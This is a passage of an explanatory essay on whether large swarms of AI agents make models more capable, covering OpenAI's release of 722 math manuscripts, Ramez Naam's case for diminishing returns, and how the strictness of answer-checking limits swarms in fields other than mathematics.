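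### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

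This release is unusually informative about failure. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems, a rate that helps readers judge the successes. The model also received much less steering than in the Navier–Stokes run, where people kept revising the prompts.

However, "a single prompt" could have started either one agent or a coordinator that started hundreds of others, and the description doesn't make clear which happened here. Any groups must have been far smaller than the one that solved Navier–Stokes, because spending 130 billion tokens on each of 4,000 problems would cost about $26 billion at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. One agent or a small group per problem seems far more likely.

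Other results also suggest that a strong model can do a lot without a huge swarm. The ten August solutions cost thousands of times less than Navier–Stokes. Another internal OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says it was a general-purpose model without a harness for searching through proof strategies. Anthropic researchers used three ordinary Claude subscriptions to formalize, in three days, a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes.

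None of these problems is a fair match for Navier–Stokes, so the comparison can't show that a few agents would have solved it. Some famous problems may also be easier than they look. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects language models to keep finding "easy" solutions to some of these problems.

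Counting solved problems can mislead for the same reason. Most open problems matter to very few people, so a recent Tom's Guide headline, *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, can sound bigger than a single proof without describing a more important result. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) therefore weighs AI's solutions by importance. It contrasts ten obscure problems that OpenAI announced as solved in 2025 with the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November using internal Claude models.

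### Naam's case against very large swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) is skeptical that adding agents makes AI much more capable. More agents bring speed, because they can solve many problems at once. But Naam argues that when it comes to solving harder problems, the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

Naam argues against the idea that vast numbers of AI researchers working in parallel could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Naam compares the measured gains from larger teams with the gains that forecasts of such an explosion assume. The measured gains are far lower at 100 agents, and the gap becomes enormous when Naam extends the curves to a billion. The billion-agent figure is an extrapolation, since nobody has run that many agents.

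Naam also cites OpenAI's own use of agents, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held steadily, doubling the tokens would bring about 7% more experiments. This is weaker evidence about swarms, because the extra tokens could have come from single agents working longer.

If n agents work independently and each has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Harder problems have a lower p, so they might need many more agents to reach the same chance of success.

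| One agent's chance | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

If one agent becomes a tenth as likely to solve a problem, the swarm needs about ten times as many agents for the same chance of success. If all the agents lack an idea that the solution requires, adding more copies doesn't help. Copies of one model also tend to try similar things, so 10,000 copies are less likely to succeed than 10,000 independent attempts would be.

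Communication could improve on this, because one agent can build on another's partial result, as the Navier–Stokes agents did when they used the Euler proof. But it can also make things worse. Azhar and Warren (2026) report in *Why one AI is better than four* that when they blended several models' answers, only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model survived.

The best reply to Naam is that the experiments are too small and too old to be a good guide to today's largest swarms. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, on short tasks. Newer models may also cooperate better. Mythos 5 did much better than the other models in Anthropic's test of group decisions, though Azhar and Warren write that they don't know why. Naam accepts that experimental data is scarcer than one would like, and plans to update the conclusion as more arrives.

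The Fermat runs give some support to this reply. The earlier agents lost track of the project without Prove2Me, but 1,000 agents with a newer model managed with a database and Git. In a model from the research group Epoch AI, whether AI research speeds up explosively depends partly on how quickly technology raises the limit on useful parallel work. The November run suggests that this limit can rise, although the supplied plan probably made coordination easier.

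Another reply is that making many attempts is very valuable when a computer can recognize the right answer. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a correct proof, Lean can pick it out. The distinction between speed and ability also matters less for very long jobs. A proof that might take one agent a century is out of reach for most practical purposes, so a swarm that finds it in four days has gained a real ability, even if it only works faster.

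In *AI Colonies Are Coming*, Giansiracusa (2026) argues that the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect societies of agents to exceed the capacities of any one model, and they note that major changes in the history of life were social. These analogies are a reason to expect some benefit from large groups, but we can't tell from them how much the ten-thousandth agent adds.

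The question matters to someone choosing how to spend a budget this year, though the economics writer Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, doubts that it matters much while models are improving so fast. The Navier–Stokes result shows that a very large swarm can solve an extremely hard problem, which counts against the stronger versions of Naam's view. But Naam may still be right about diminishing returns, because the result doesn't show that 10,000 agents were much better at it than 1,000.

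### How far the results carry over

Mathematics is an unusually good field for a swarm because an almost perfect check costs so little. Suppose a fraction p of attempts is right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are really right is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

If one attempt in 1,000 is right and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, only about one accepted answer in 11 is right. Adding agents doesn't change that proportion, because a larger swarm produces more wrong answers along with more right ones. To make 90% of the accepted answers right, the checker could wrongly accept only about one bad answer in 9,000. A tired human reviewer can't meet that standard, though the proof checker Lean plausibly can.

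Software falls in between. Tests are easy to run, but they cover only what someone thought to test. Carlini's C compiler passed nearly all its tests but couldn't replace an ordinary compiler, and Cursor's browser, as Lin acknowledges, fell well short of finished software. Even in mathematics, a correct result may not be useful. Most of the September Fermat code is machine-written and not yet in a form suitable for Lean's main library. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

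In many other fields, checking an answer takes longer than producing it. If 1,000 agents each propose a new material and a laboratory can test ten a week, testing them all takes almost two years. For a business strategy or a legal argument, there may be no agreed test, and a reviewer may prefer the most persuasive answer. The large mathematical runs are poor evidence that a swarm would do well on such work. They are better evidence that it would do well on jobs with a clear goal and a quick, strict check, such as finding a faster version of a program that must give exactly the same output.

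An operator in another field can estimate how good the check is before paying for a large swarm by mixing 300 answers known to be wrong into the material for review. If the reviewers reject all 300, they probably accept fewer than 1% of wrong answers. By the formula above, if they accept 1%, at least one attempt in 12 must be right for 90% of accepted answers to be right. If right answers are much rarer than that, the operator needs to make the check stricter before adding agents.
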